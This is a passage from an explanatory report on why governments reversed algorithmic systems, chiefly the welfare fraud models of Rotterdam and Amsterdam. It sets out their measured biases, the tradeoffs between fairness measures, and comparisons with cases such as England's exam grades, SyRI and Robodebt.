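The city's code included a test of whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city never ran it. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contrasts this failing with Amsterdam's later efforts. De Rotte said the city had run similar tests and found that some groups were overrepresented among the highest scores. The city changed the inputs four times but could not remove the bias. In the same year, the city politician Richard Moti maintained that there was "no bias in both the input and output".

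Lighthouse Reports dates the suspension to mid-2021 and WIRED to late 2021. The city's executive wrote that it last used the model in 2021, and the municipality's entry in the national algorithm register lists the model as out of use from the start of 2022. All four accounts place the end of its use more than a year before the full investigation appeared in March 2023. Until then, only partial information had been public. The radio program Argos reported on the model in December 2021, and Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* describes a partial audit done while the city was still withholding the training data.

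Some later accounts credit the journalists with ending the algorithm's use. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) says that Rotterdam discontinued the algorithm in 2023 after the Lighthouse report, although the paper's own table has it in service from 2018 to 2021. In 2023 the city instead stopped work on a replacement. It told the council in June that it had paused development, and told a newspaper in July that it had called the new system off. The press coverage and questions from the data protection authority may have contributed to that decision. In the algorithm register, the city says it found that it could not currently develop a model that fits its policy.

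### The replies from Accenture and the city

In 2017 Accenture promised that its methods would produce "unbiased citizen outcomes". When WIRED asked about the model, a spokesperson said the company had delivered a "startup model" and handed it over when its contract ended in 2018, but declined to comment on the lack of transparency. The company's defense has some merit, because the reporters analyzed a version from 2020 and 2021, when the city had been in charge for two years. But about 70% of the inputs, including gender and language, were the same as in the 2017–2018 version.

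Rotterdam accepted the finding of bias and said that no such model could be completely free of it. It was more open than any other city the reporters approached, and de Rotte said the city wanted to learn from others. But it rejected the idea that the model had accused anyone of fraud. In Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), the executive described a re-examination as a routine interview to check whether a benefit still fits a person's situation. It said the interview was the same whether the person had been selected by chance or by the model, and that most problems it found were errors to correct.

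People did not experience the procedure that way, though the account may be accurate. The foundation Algorithm Audit, acting on its own initiative and not for the city, had a group of experts and interested parties review the case. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) reports the group's view that an invitation can feel like an accusation even if it isn't one on paper. The group would allow a city more freedom to profile people if the purpose really was to help them correct mistakes.

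The group accepted profiling by age, missed appointments and shared housing, but rejected gender, neighborhood, literacy, number of children and visits to a psychologist as criteria. Age had been the strongest factor in Rotterdam's model, so the model's inputs were not all wrong. But the group concluded that boosted trees are too complex for a city to explain to people why it selected them. The interior minister had told parliament in 2022 that officials must give people this explanation during any investigation that follows from an algorithm.

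### How Rotterdam chooses people now

De Rotte said in 2023 that the city selected people for re-examination at random after it stopped using the model. The city runs fraud investigations separately. According to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Een pakkans van 100%* (2023), these begin with a report from a resident or staff member, or with a database match showing, for example, that someone earns a wage while receiving a full benefit. The city uses no algorithm to choose them. It completed 279 fraud investigations in 2022 and planned 700 for 2023.

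The consequences of a check have also become milder. The city issued 2,400 penalties in 2019 and 749 in 2021, and it has relaxed its rules on gifts from friends and family and on adults who share a home. A lawyer who has handled dozens of appeals against the city's penalties said complaints about investigations had fallen. These changes help everyone the city wrongly suspects, no matter how it selects them. At the council's request, the city's auditors later reviewed its algorithms and were much less critical than in 2021, according to Gemeente.nu, a news site for local officials.

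Random selection probably wastes more interviews than the model did, about 105 more per 1,000 people if the city's accuracy figure was right, but it spreads them evenly across all recipients. It also produces the representative records that the model never had, which the city would need to test another model.

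## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare fraud model

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing a welfare model called Smart Check (*Slimme Check*). As scandals broke over other Dutch systems, the city tried to learn from them. It chose a model that staff could interpret, gave it few inputs, asked outsiders to review it and tested it for bias before using it on anyone. In a live pilot in 2023 the model still seemed to treat groups unequally, and the city stopped it that November.

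### Fewer investigations, more errors found

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to the enforcement department. Investigators there can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant and sometimes visit their home unannounced. Payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Harry Bodaar, a former fraud investigator who advises the city on welfare policy. Bodaar spoke to reporters for Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

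Amsterdam wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. The model was supposed to flag fewer applicants than caseworkers did, and to find errors in a larger share of the applications it flagged. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the city also wanted to keep people out of debt, because people who receive too much welfare have to pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people a year from debt collection and save €2.4 million.

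City employees would decide what happened to a flagged application. In *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, the city said that one enforcement officer would check whether the application really needed investigating, a second would investigate it, and an employee of another department would make the decision.

### Fifteen inputs and 3,400 old investigations

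The city used an explainable boosting machine, which, like Rotterdam's model, combines many small decision trees. But each tree normally looks at only one characteristic. The program can therefore combine all the trees about a person's assets, for example, into one curve showing how the score changes with assets. This lets a caseworker see how much each fact contributed to the score, which Rotterdam's model did not allow.

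Smart Check's 15 inputs (Rotterdam's model had 315) included the applicant's income, assets, earlier benefits, housing situation and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal a person's likely ethnic group. An older Amsterdam scoring tool, the Fraud Scorecard, had used gender, parenthood, education and neighborhood. The designers knew that the remaining inputs might still act as proxies for the ones they had left out.

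Amsterdam trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation. The model scored each application and flagged those above 0.56.

### The first version

Officials chose to measure bias by comparing the share of all people in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, so that the burden of needless investigations would fall evenly. They ran the first version of the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants.

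The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which governments rarely do before introducing a model. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Lighthouse Reports found that, overall, the first version of the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers.

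The caseworkers' bias may have helped produce the opposite bias in the model, because uneven selection can skew training records, as it may have done in Rotterdam. If caseworkers sent Dutch applicants to investigators on weaker grounds, those investigations would have found fewer errors, and the model would have learned to favor Dutch applicants. No one has tested this explanation.

### Correcting the records

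The team expected the city to cancel the project if they couldn't fix the bias. They reweighted the training data, changing how much each record counted, and left the model's inputs unchanged.

Suppose the records cover 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and investigators found a serious problem with 40 of the first group and 60 of the second. Developers can set the program to count each Western record with a problem as 1.25 records and each one without a problem as about 0.83, and swap these weights for the non-Western group. Each group then appears to have 50 problems in 100, so the program is much less likely to treat characteristics common among non-Western applicants as signs of a problem.

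After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. It was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. The city claimed in the algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than its existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic.

The team had corrected only the differences by nationality. Parents who looked after children full time had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap. The city had not tested for this gap, which Lighthouse Reports later found when it analyzed the model. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighborhoods, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

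### The pilot

The city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications between spring and late summer 2023, though accounts differ on the exact dates. This time a flag could lead to an investigation.

| Stage | Nationality | Sex | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | More wrongful flags for Dutch nationals | More for women | The standard for comparison |
| First version | 30% more for non-Dutch applicants, almost twice as many for non-Western as for Western ones | 14% more for men | – |
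| Reweighted version, in tests | Almost equal for Western and non-Western applicants | Not corrected | 20% more accurate than caseworkers |
| Reweighted version, in the pilot | More for Dutch nationals | 22% more for women | More investigations, about the same share of errors found |

The bias had returned in the opposite direction and now resembled the caseworkers' own. The model also sent more people to investigators, although its main practical aim was to send fewer.

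Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low. About half the applications in the training records had a problem, so a score of 0.56 meant a slightly better than even chance of one. If only 7% of ordinary applications have a problem, and they otherwise resemble the training records, the same score means a chance of about 9%. The error was serious, but the city could have fixed it easily by raising the threshold to about 0.94, where the chance would again be slightly better than even.

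The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose the model flagged 20% of the 1,600 applicants and half of those flags, 160, were wrong. If the pilot covered equal numbers of men and women, a 22% gap would mean about 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged. A model that treated the sexes identically would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. A longer pilot would have helped settle the matter, and Paul de Koning, who managed this one, wanted about 12 more months.

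The city's account is more favorable. On openresearch.amsterdam, its research platform, it says that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The accounts may differ because of how the model was compared with the old method. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could compare it only with their earlier results. Privacy law also prevented the city from sharing individual records with Lighthouse Reports, so the city ran the reporters' tests on the real data and gave them totals. In both accounts, the city couldn't show that the model was free of discrimination.

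### Why fairness measures conflict

The first version looks biased against different groups depending on the measure. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for it:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of people without a problem who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

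The model favored Dutch applicants on the first three measures. On the last, its flags were less reliable for Dutch applicants, so it put them under suspicion on weaker evidence.

The groups differed in their *base rate*, the share of people who really had a problem according to investigators. The figures imply a base rate of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a formula that links the base rate to the errors:

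F = p/(1 − p) × w/(1 − w) × c

- **F** is the share of people without a problem who get flagged.
- **p** is the base rate.
- **w** is the share of flags that are wrong.
- **c** is the share of real problems that the model catches.

Suppose the city made flags equally reliable, with one in three wrong for each group, and caught 59% of the real problems in each. By the formula, it would still wrongly flag 44% of honest foreign applicants for investigation, compared with 26% of honest Dutch applicants. The group with more real problems gets more flags. Because the error rate per flag is the same, that group also gets more wrongful flags, and these are spread over fewer honest applicants.

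Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right, because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants. According to *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017), the conflict disappears if the groups have equal base rates or if the model perfectly separates people who will reoffend from those who won't.

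A model can treat two groups equally on several measures at once, although Lighthouse Reports compares the problem to whack-a-mole, in which reducing one gap always increases another. If the model flagged 346 of every 1,000 applicants in both groups and got 137 of those flags wrong, the groups would be equal on three of the four measures in the table, including the one Amsterdam chose. But the model would flag 34% of the non-Dutch people without a problem and 26% of the Dutch ones. It would also catch 35% of the real problems among non-Dutch applicants, compared with 44% among Dutch applicants.

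No formula can determine which inequality is the least bad. The city treated the reliability of flags as a measure of efficiency and cared more about who was needlessly investigated. Others would choose differently. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophy paper, argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness at all. Defenders of equal reliability can argue that a score should mean the same thing for everyone.

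All of these measures also depend on investigators' judgments of who had a problem. If investigators judged foreign applicants more harshly, that would explain part of the difference in base rates, and a flag could look reliable only because the model shared the investigators' bias.

### The people the model would score

Amsterdam's Participation Council, a group of up to 15 people that included welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city on work and income policy. City staff presented Smart Check to the Council in late 2021. After two more meetings, the Council advised the city in March 2022 to stop the project, two months before the first version showed bias against migrants.

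The Council called it discriminatory to treat an applicant's year of birth as a sign of risk, and it objected to the lack of democratic control over how the city used people's data. More broadly, it wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was excessive. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, recalled that "everyone was against it."

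The city removed age and some other variables, then continued. De Koning doubted that any version would have won the Council over, because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. De Koning was probably right about the outcome, but this explanation makes the objection sound less reasonable than it was. Removing age addressed only one complaint, and even a more accurate model would still have scored every applicant to find a small minority.

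The city had a partial answer. Caseworkers already read every application, and the model was supposed to reduce the number of people who were investigated. It also looked for honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud and can leave people in debt. But if the aim was to help people correct mistakes, the Council could fairly ask why their applications had to go to the enforcement department.

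De Zwart shared the Council's view and told the city in November 2023 to stop using the model. De Zwart thought it would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify the risk. Amnesty International (2023) made the broader claim that algorithmic systems free of bias are practically impossible. The city council had less influence. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said councilors learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start, after years of work.

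### Why the city stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023. The city could not rule out that the model discriminated, and Groot Wassink later said it would have been very hard to defend a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The city council agreed to the decision in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for a review by the consulting firm Deloitte.

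Judged by the city's own aims, the main problem with Smart Check was a flaw in the system. It was supposed to reduce investigations and treat groups equally, and in the pilot it did neither. Testing exposed the flaw and limited the damage. Amsterdam's model was used on fewer than 1,600 people, while Rotterdam used its model for about four years before shelving it.

The Participation Council rejected the tradeoff itself, more data and suspicion in return for better-targeted checks, before anyone knew how well the model worked. The city ran the pilot over the Council's objection, so it would probably have kept a model that passed. But the political climate made a second chance unlikely. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that officials ended the project as political pressure mounted, and that the team knew it would be hard to get approval for another year.

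By requiring certainty that the model did not discriminate, the city chose to treat fairness as a constraint instead of weighing it against better checks. The model failed this standard, but no pilot of 1,600 applications could have provided that certainty, and the caseworkers would have failed the same test.

### Was the old process any better?

When the joint investigation appeared in June 2025, some of the people involved criticized the city's return to caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, said that going back to them was also a decision. The city's own analysis had found caseworkers biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked, "Why do we hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents?" Chen noted that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically.

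There are some reasons to hold a model to a higher standard than caseworkers. One model screens every application, so a single fault affects every applicant, while different caseworkers may make different mistakes. Henk Kroon, an advocate for welfare recipients, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls" when a person tried to challenge an error. But using one model also makes testing easier. The city could rerun Smart Check on old applications and correct its training data, which it can't do with caseworkers.

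The comparison with caseworkers is therefore necessary, but it doesn't by itself favor the model. The pilot version erred in the same direction as the caseworkers and found errors at about the same rate, so based on Lighthouse Reports' evidence, the city gave up very little by stopping. It might have given up more if a higher threshold had restored the advantage the model showed in earlier tests.

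Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated and said the Council had always thought so. But its members wanted benefits that kept up with the cost of living, fewer demands for documents and less distrust, and had not asked for a fairer way to choose suspects. De Zwart suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply.

Bodaar said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The city had promised a report on bias among its staff but had postponed it several times by the time of the investigation. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 letter to the city council, Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not prevent bias entirely because every human being has it. A second employee checks each decision, and the city planned to try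 random checks alongside those prompted by tips or other signals.

Like Rotterdam's, these random checks would produce the representative records that Smart Check never had. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which audits a public employment agency using five years of real decisions, notes that there are still few independent evaluations of the AI systems that governments use in welfare and employment.

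## What separated the flawed systems from the rejected tradeoffs

Five of the nine reversals in Boston, San Francisco, England and the Netherlands came mainly from system flaws, three from rejected tradeoffs and one from an omitted cost.

| Case | Main ground | Stated aim | Did it meet the aim? | What it left out | Who lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston start times | Omitted cost | Later high school starts, earlier elementary dismissals, cheaper busing | Yes, on paper | The burden of changing family routines | Families with young children |
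| San Francisco school assignment | System flaw | Less segregation, fairer access | No | Parents' time and worry | Families without time to research schools |
| San Francisco school zones | Rejected tradeoff | Diverse schools close to home | Only in simulations | Little, since officials saw the options | Families who would have had fewer schools to choose from |
| England's exam grades | Rejected tradeoff | Each student's likeliest grade, steady national standards | Standards mostly, individual grades often not | Students' own work, in larger classes | Students with grades below their teachers' predictions |
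| England's housing formula | Rejected tradeoff | 300,000 homes a year, more of them in unaffordable areas | Yes, on paper | Loss of countryside | Residents of rural and suburban districts |
| Dutch childcare benefits model | System flaw | Early detection of mistakes | Unknown | Harm to people under suspicion | Foreign parents |
| SyRI | System flaw | Detection of fraud through linked records | No evidence that it did | Privacy | Residents of poor neighborhoods |
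| Rotterdam welfare model | System flaw | Better-targeted checks | Slightly better than chance | Harm to people with nothing to hide | Young people, mothers, people with poor Dutch |
| Amsterdam welfare model | System flaw | Fewer investigations, equal treatment | No | Objections to scoring every applicant | Applicants it flagged wrongly |

The reversals also differed in who exposed the problem and how long that took.

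| Case | Who exposed the problem | Launch to reversal | Replacement | What came after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston start times | Parents | 15 days | The old start times | The district kept its new bus routes |
| San Francisco school assignment | Parents and the school board | About 7 years | None yet | Still in use in October 2026 |
| San Francisco school zones | The school board | Nearly 6 years, without ever being used | Guaranteed neighborhood schools from 2028 | Staff must draw the attendance areas |
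| England's exam grades | Students | 4 days | The higher of the teacher's grade and the model's | Results returned close to the 2019 pattern by 2023 |
| England's housing formula | Conservative MPs | 4 months | The old formula, plus 35% for 20 large cities | A similar formula in 2024 |
| Dutch childcare benefits model | People who worked with parents, journalists, the data protection authority | At least 6 years | At first, a version without the nationality indicator | The government resigned and promised compensation |
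| SyRI | Campaigners and a court | About 6 years | None | A new data-sharing bill |
| Rotterdam welfare model | The city's auditors | 4 years | Random selection | The city gave up on a successor |
| Amsterdam welfare model | The city's own tests | Less than a year | Caseworkers | The city planned some random checks |

### Where the sorting is contested

Whether the exam grading model was a flawed system or a rejected tradeoff depends on which of the ministers' two requests counts as its aim. If the aim was to keep national standards steady, the model worked and people rejected the tradeoff, but if the aim was to give each student their most likely grade, the model was flawed.

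Boston's plan is better described as one that failed to account for disruption, which the district itself blamed for the withdrawal. It also resembles a rejected tradeoff, because some opponents would have refused any schedule that started young children earlier for the sake of teenagers.

San Francisco's school district adopted its assignment algorithm to reduce segregation, but segregation rose. That counts against the view, which an economist might hold, that the algorithm was a sound program with the wrong goal.

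In the Netherlands, some critics of SyRI and of Amsterdam's model opposed searching poor people's records for fraud at all, so they would have rejected an accurate system too. The deciding factor was unlawfulness for SyRI and the risk of discrimination for Amsterdam's pilot, not this objection.

### Four markers of a flaw

The clearest sign of a flawed system is that it failed at its own goal, if someone measured the results. Amsterdam wanted fewer investigations, but its pilot produced more. Outsiders can't apply this test to the childcare benefits model or SyRI because they have no accuracy figures for either. Rotterdam did measure its model, which beat random selection. The flaw was in which groups the model singled out, and an overall accuracy figure can't show that.

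Another sign of a flawed system is that **objections hold up in individual cases**. Anyone with the file could check whether a parent accused by the Dutch tax authority had committed fraud. A Boston parent's complaint about a 7:15 school start was just as sincere, but checking it would not have revealed a mistake in the schedule. The exam grades fall in between, because no student could prove that they would have passed an exam nobody sat, but students in larger classes were right that the formula had ignored their own work.

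This check can miss bias. A woman called in by the city of Rotterdam could not know that the model would have scored an otherwise identical man lower. People need evidence of how a system treats others before they can complain of bias.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examined 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions in 19 countries. Among resolved cases, challengers with at least some access to evidence about the system won 101 of 109, while those with none won 1 of 11. Stewart warns that selection effects almost certainly explain much of this gap. The coding may also explain some of it. In borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim, so the measure partly reflects who had a good case to begin with.

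Six of the eight cases that challengers lost despite having access to the evidence were against online platforms. The challengers in those six had full access, but they lost because American law shields platforms from liability, so evidence of what a system did was not enough for a court to act.

Agreement among outside experts is good evidence of a flaw but much weaker evidence that the flaw caused the reversal. Planners and consultants agreed that the housing formula used poor household projections, but the government dropped the formula and kept the outdated projections. In Boston, experts mostly accepted the arithmetic and disagreed about what the district should have counted.

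Expert review can also stop a system before it causes protest. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand et al., 2022) describes how the German state of Baden-Württemberg invited outsiders to evaluate a trial of PRECOBS, a program that predicts where crimes will occur. The review informed the state's decision not to go ahead.

**A fix that changes people's verdict on a system** is the most convincing sign that they objected to a flaw, because it separates the flaw from everything else they disliked. After independent researchers found flaws in a program that warns hospitals of sepsis, its maker, the American health software company Epic, rebuilt it. Johnson and colleagues report that the new version used different inputs and predicted a different outcome. They contrast such systems with surveillance tools, whose critics would object just as much to a more accurate version.

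A fix can also show that the main harm came from something other than the flaw it corrected. The Dutch benefits office removed nationality from its model in 2018, but families still faced ruinous debts because the repayment rule remained. In most of the other cases nobody tried a fix in real use, so what it would have changed is hypothetical.

### Three markers of a rejected tradeoff

The housing formula had **concentrated, visible losses and diffuse gains**. Villagers could see which fields they might lose, while the people who would have moved into the new homes mostly didn't know they would benefit. But the Dutch benefit systems and Rotterdam's model had the same pattern, placing heavy burdens on a minority in return for small savings to every taxpayer. Boston's plan changed the hours of most schools, so its losses were hardly concentrated.

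The cases differ more clearly in how visible the losses were. Boston published a start time for every school at once, England gave every student a grade on the same morning, and anyone could work out a council's housing number. Dutch parents received letters individually and often couldn't learn why. Visible losses help explain why some systems were reversed quickly, but they don't show whether a system was flawed.

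If people still object after a system has been corrected, that is a stronger sign that they reject the tradeoff itself. Amsterdam removed age from its model after the Participation Council complained, but the Council still opposed the project. England's 2024 housing formula corrected the worst inputs of the 2020 version, but opponents still objected to the numbers.

**The return of the same proposal** can be a misleading sign of a rejected tradeoff, because flawed systems come back too, as the "Super SyRI" bill shows. Johnson and colleagues found that PredPol, an American company selling crime predictions, changed its name to Geolitica a month after the Los Angeles police stopped using its product. It still had contracts with other cities.

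Chappidi and Singh (2026) had to leave some systems out of their sample of abandoned AI in *To Build or Not to Build?* because so many had been brought back. Malta, for instance, stopped a video surveillance program and years later appointed a new board to oversee it.

A proposal's return helps distinguish a flawed system from a rejected tradeoff only if the proposal has changed. England's housing formula returned with more stable inputs but largely the same losers, which is good evidence that the remaining dispute was about the tradeoff. A crime prediction program that returns unchanged under a new name doesn't provide such evidence, because its return shows only that someone still wants to sell it.

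### Robodebt and Oregon's treatment list

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, had all four markers of a flaw. It looked for welfare overpayments by comparing the income people reported with their annual tax records. Benefits depended on income in each two-week period, but the program spread the annual figure evenly over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the months when they were rightly on benefits. The scheme failed at its own aim because it demanded money that people didn't owe. Payslips could prove the error in each case, and using real fortnightly earnings would have removed the false debts. Outside judgment also went against the scheme, and *The Automated Welfare State* (2023) quotes the judge who approved the class action settlement calling it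 a "massive failure of public administration". Yet external tribunals corrected only 0.05% of the debts, because few people had the means to pursue an appeal. As in the Dutch cases, the losses fell on a minority and any savings would have gone to taxpayers in general, so that pattern alone would have made Robodebt look like a rejected tradeoff.

Oregon's 1990 ranking of medical treatments was both a flawed system and a rejected tradeoff. The state wanted Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, to cover treatments in order of priority until the money ran out. A commission ranked pairs of conditions and treatments with a formula that compared cost with health gained, and every commissioner found the result unacceptable. *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, by DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the program, reports that cheap treatments for minor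 problems, such as teeth pushed out of line by thumb sucking, ranked above treatments for very serious illnesses. The list was flawed partly because it did not match published estimates of cost-effectiveness. Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996), in *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness*, found a correlation of −0.08 between the two, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. But better data would probably not have saved the list, because correct arithmetic can also produce the kind of ranking that the commissioners disliked. Suppose a $100 dental treatment adds the equivalent of 0.01 years of healthy life, and a $40,000 operation adds two years. The dental treatment costs $10,000 per healthy year and the operation $20,000, so the dental treatment ranks higher. The commission concluded that such a formula cannot measure how important it is to treat a condition. It ranked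 17 broad categories instead, with lifesaving treatment of acute illness at the top, and moved some treatments by hand.

### Whether backlash tracks severity

Protest did not track harm, since the most damaging systems lasted longest. Boston withdrew its school start-time plan before it took effect. The exam grades did real harm, but the government reversed them within days. The Dutch childcare benefits model ran for at least six years and Robodebt for three.

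Part of the reason is that some people had more influence. Many critics of Boston's algorithm came from the wealthier parts of the city, and some opponents of the housing formula sat in Parliament. People on welfare have less money and time to fight back, and officials may already suspect them of cheating. But wealth can't be the whole explanation, because the students who won back their grades came from every kind of school.

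Johnson and colleagues built a timeline of events for each of their 40 cases to see what speeds up a reversal. Algorithms in consumer products were reversed faster than those that organizations used on people who might not know about them. Oregon had spent four years piloting a tool that predicted child maltreatment when the Associated Press published a critical story. Officials dropped the tool about two weeks later.

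Going to court took much longer. Lawyers for people whose home care Idaho had cut using an algorithm spent 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts. Johnson and colleagues also found that systems were harder to drop when other procedures depended on them. Boston could return to its old timetable overnight, but a benefits office that stops using its model still needs a way to decide whom to check.

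In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions from 43 disputes, some of which Johnson and colleagues had also studied. Four disputes ended within the year they began: the English exam grades, two chatbots and an algorithm that Stanford used to distribute COVID-19 vaccines. In each one, the harm was concrete, people could see who had caused it, and an easy alternative was available, such as the teachers' grades that England's exam boards already had on file.

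A strong campaign could not make up for a lack of these conditions. In São Paulo, opponents of facial recognition in the metro were organized and visible, but the authorities argued that giving up the system would cost more than keeping it. Even a victory may change little for years. Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace its home care system and still had not finished in 2026.

Two Australian schemes suggest how much early notice matters. In 2021 the public learned that the disability insurance agency planned to replace caseworkers' evaluations with scores that would assign each person one of 400 standard budgets. The agency shelved the plan that July, before using it on anyone. The other scheme, Robodebt, reached people as individual debt notices, and each recipient had to work out alone whether the fault was theirs. The comparison is rough because the schemes differed in other ways, but it fits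 the contrast between Boston and the Dutch benefits office.

Who suffers the harm may also affect the response. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyzed 962 incidents in a public database of AI failures and found tentative evidence that organizations receive more substantial responses than individual users. Microsoft opened a formal investigation within a month after one of its systems harmed an organization, but it responded with a blog post when its chatbot Tay posted racist messages. Only 48 of the incidents had a recorded response, which is a small sample to generalize from.

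The speed of a reversal is poor evidence of how bad a system was, because it depends heavily on whether people learn of their losses at the same time and whether officials have an alternative.

### Reasons that officials gave

Redden and colleagues carried out the research behind Carnegie UK's count of 61 cancelled systems. They asked experts for examples, searched news reports and government documents, and interviewed 23 people for 12 detailed case studies. They then recorded every reason for each cancellation, so one system can appear several times:

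| Reason for cancellation | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about whether the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 |

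Redden and colleagues' list of reasons has no category for a system that worked correctly but produced a result people refused to accept. They would have had to record such a case under protest or political intervention, where it would look the same as a protest against a broken system. Flaws appear to be the most common reason for reversal, because officials doubted the effectiveness of half the systems. But officials may also prefer announcing that a system didn't work to admitting that they lost an argument about values.

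Of the 61 cases, 18 were bans or moratoriums that came before any known use, many of them on facial recognition. Another 31 involved systems already in use, and 18 of those systems ended because of a government review or a legal challenge.

The reasons also change with the source. Chappidi and Singh compared 91 abandoned systems from a database of AI incidents with 17 that practitioners described in a survey. The practitioners' employers had abandoned 12 of the 17 and continued with five that the practitioners thought they should have dropped.

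| Factor | Incident database (91 systems) | Practitioner survey (17 systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 89% | 18% |
| Problems in development, such as poor data or performance | About a quarter | 82% |
| Lack of money, staff or computing power | 4% | 53% |

The survey is tiny and covers private companies as well as public bodies, so its percentages are not reliable estimates. The contrast with the database is still instructive, because incident databases collect what journalists report, and journalists write about discrimination and surveillance but rarely about teams that give up because their data are poor.

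### Systems that never met a backlash

All of these studies have a larger gap because they can't include systems nobody noticed. Suppose a country has 30 flawed benefit models and 30 school timetables that impose a tradeoff parents refuse. Parents notice all the timetables, but outsiders discover only 10 of the models. The public record would then contain three rejected tradeoffs for every flawed system, even though the two are equally common.

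Governments do little to close this gap. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that only 18% of countries require public disclosure of the algorithmic systems governments use. Canada, one of the exceptions, publishes a register of AI in its federal agencies.

Tech Monitor reported that Britain's welfare department had dropped six AI prototypes after problems with reliability, testing and scaling up. The department's annual report had presented two of them as successes, and the cancellations became public only through the Guardian's freedom of information requests. Nobody had protested, because the public barely knew the prototypes existed.

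Researchers at the University of Eastern Finland and Aalto University found that the generative AI projects they studied in public administration often continued even when the tools worked poorly. Innovation teams could justify the projects in so many ways that it was hard to declare the tools a failure and stop.

The counts of cancelled systems also leave out successful ones, such as San Francisco's start-time program. Estimating how often public algorithms fail, or which failures are most common, would need a list of the systems that governments run, and most governments have not published one.

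## What AI-assisted policymaking can take from each kind of reversal

AI-assisted policymaking is the use of AI systems to help set objectives, generate and compare options, draft rules or summarize public opinion. Most of the systems that governments reversed could only calculate a result. Because language models can also discuss a result, they might draw out people's objections before a decision instead of after it, but they might also persuade people to accept a bad plan.

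### What governments use AI for

The best-documented use of AI in policymaking is summarizing public views. The British government runs about 600 consultations a year, some of which attract more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI built a tool, Consult, that proposes themes for each question. Officials edit the list, and a language model then labels each response with the themes it mentions. For the Incubator's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 reviewers checked the labels on 87,738 responses to a consultation on health and disability benefits.

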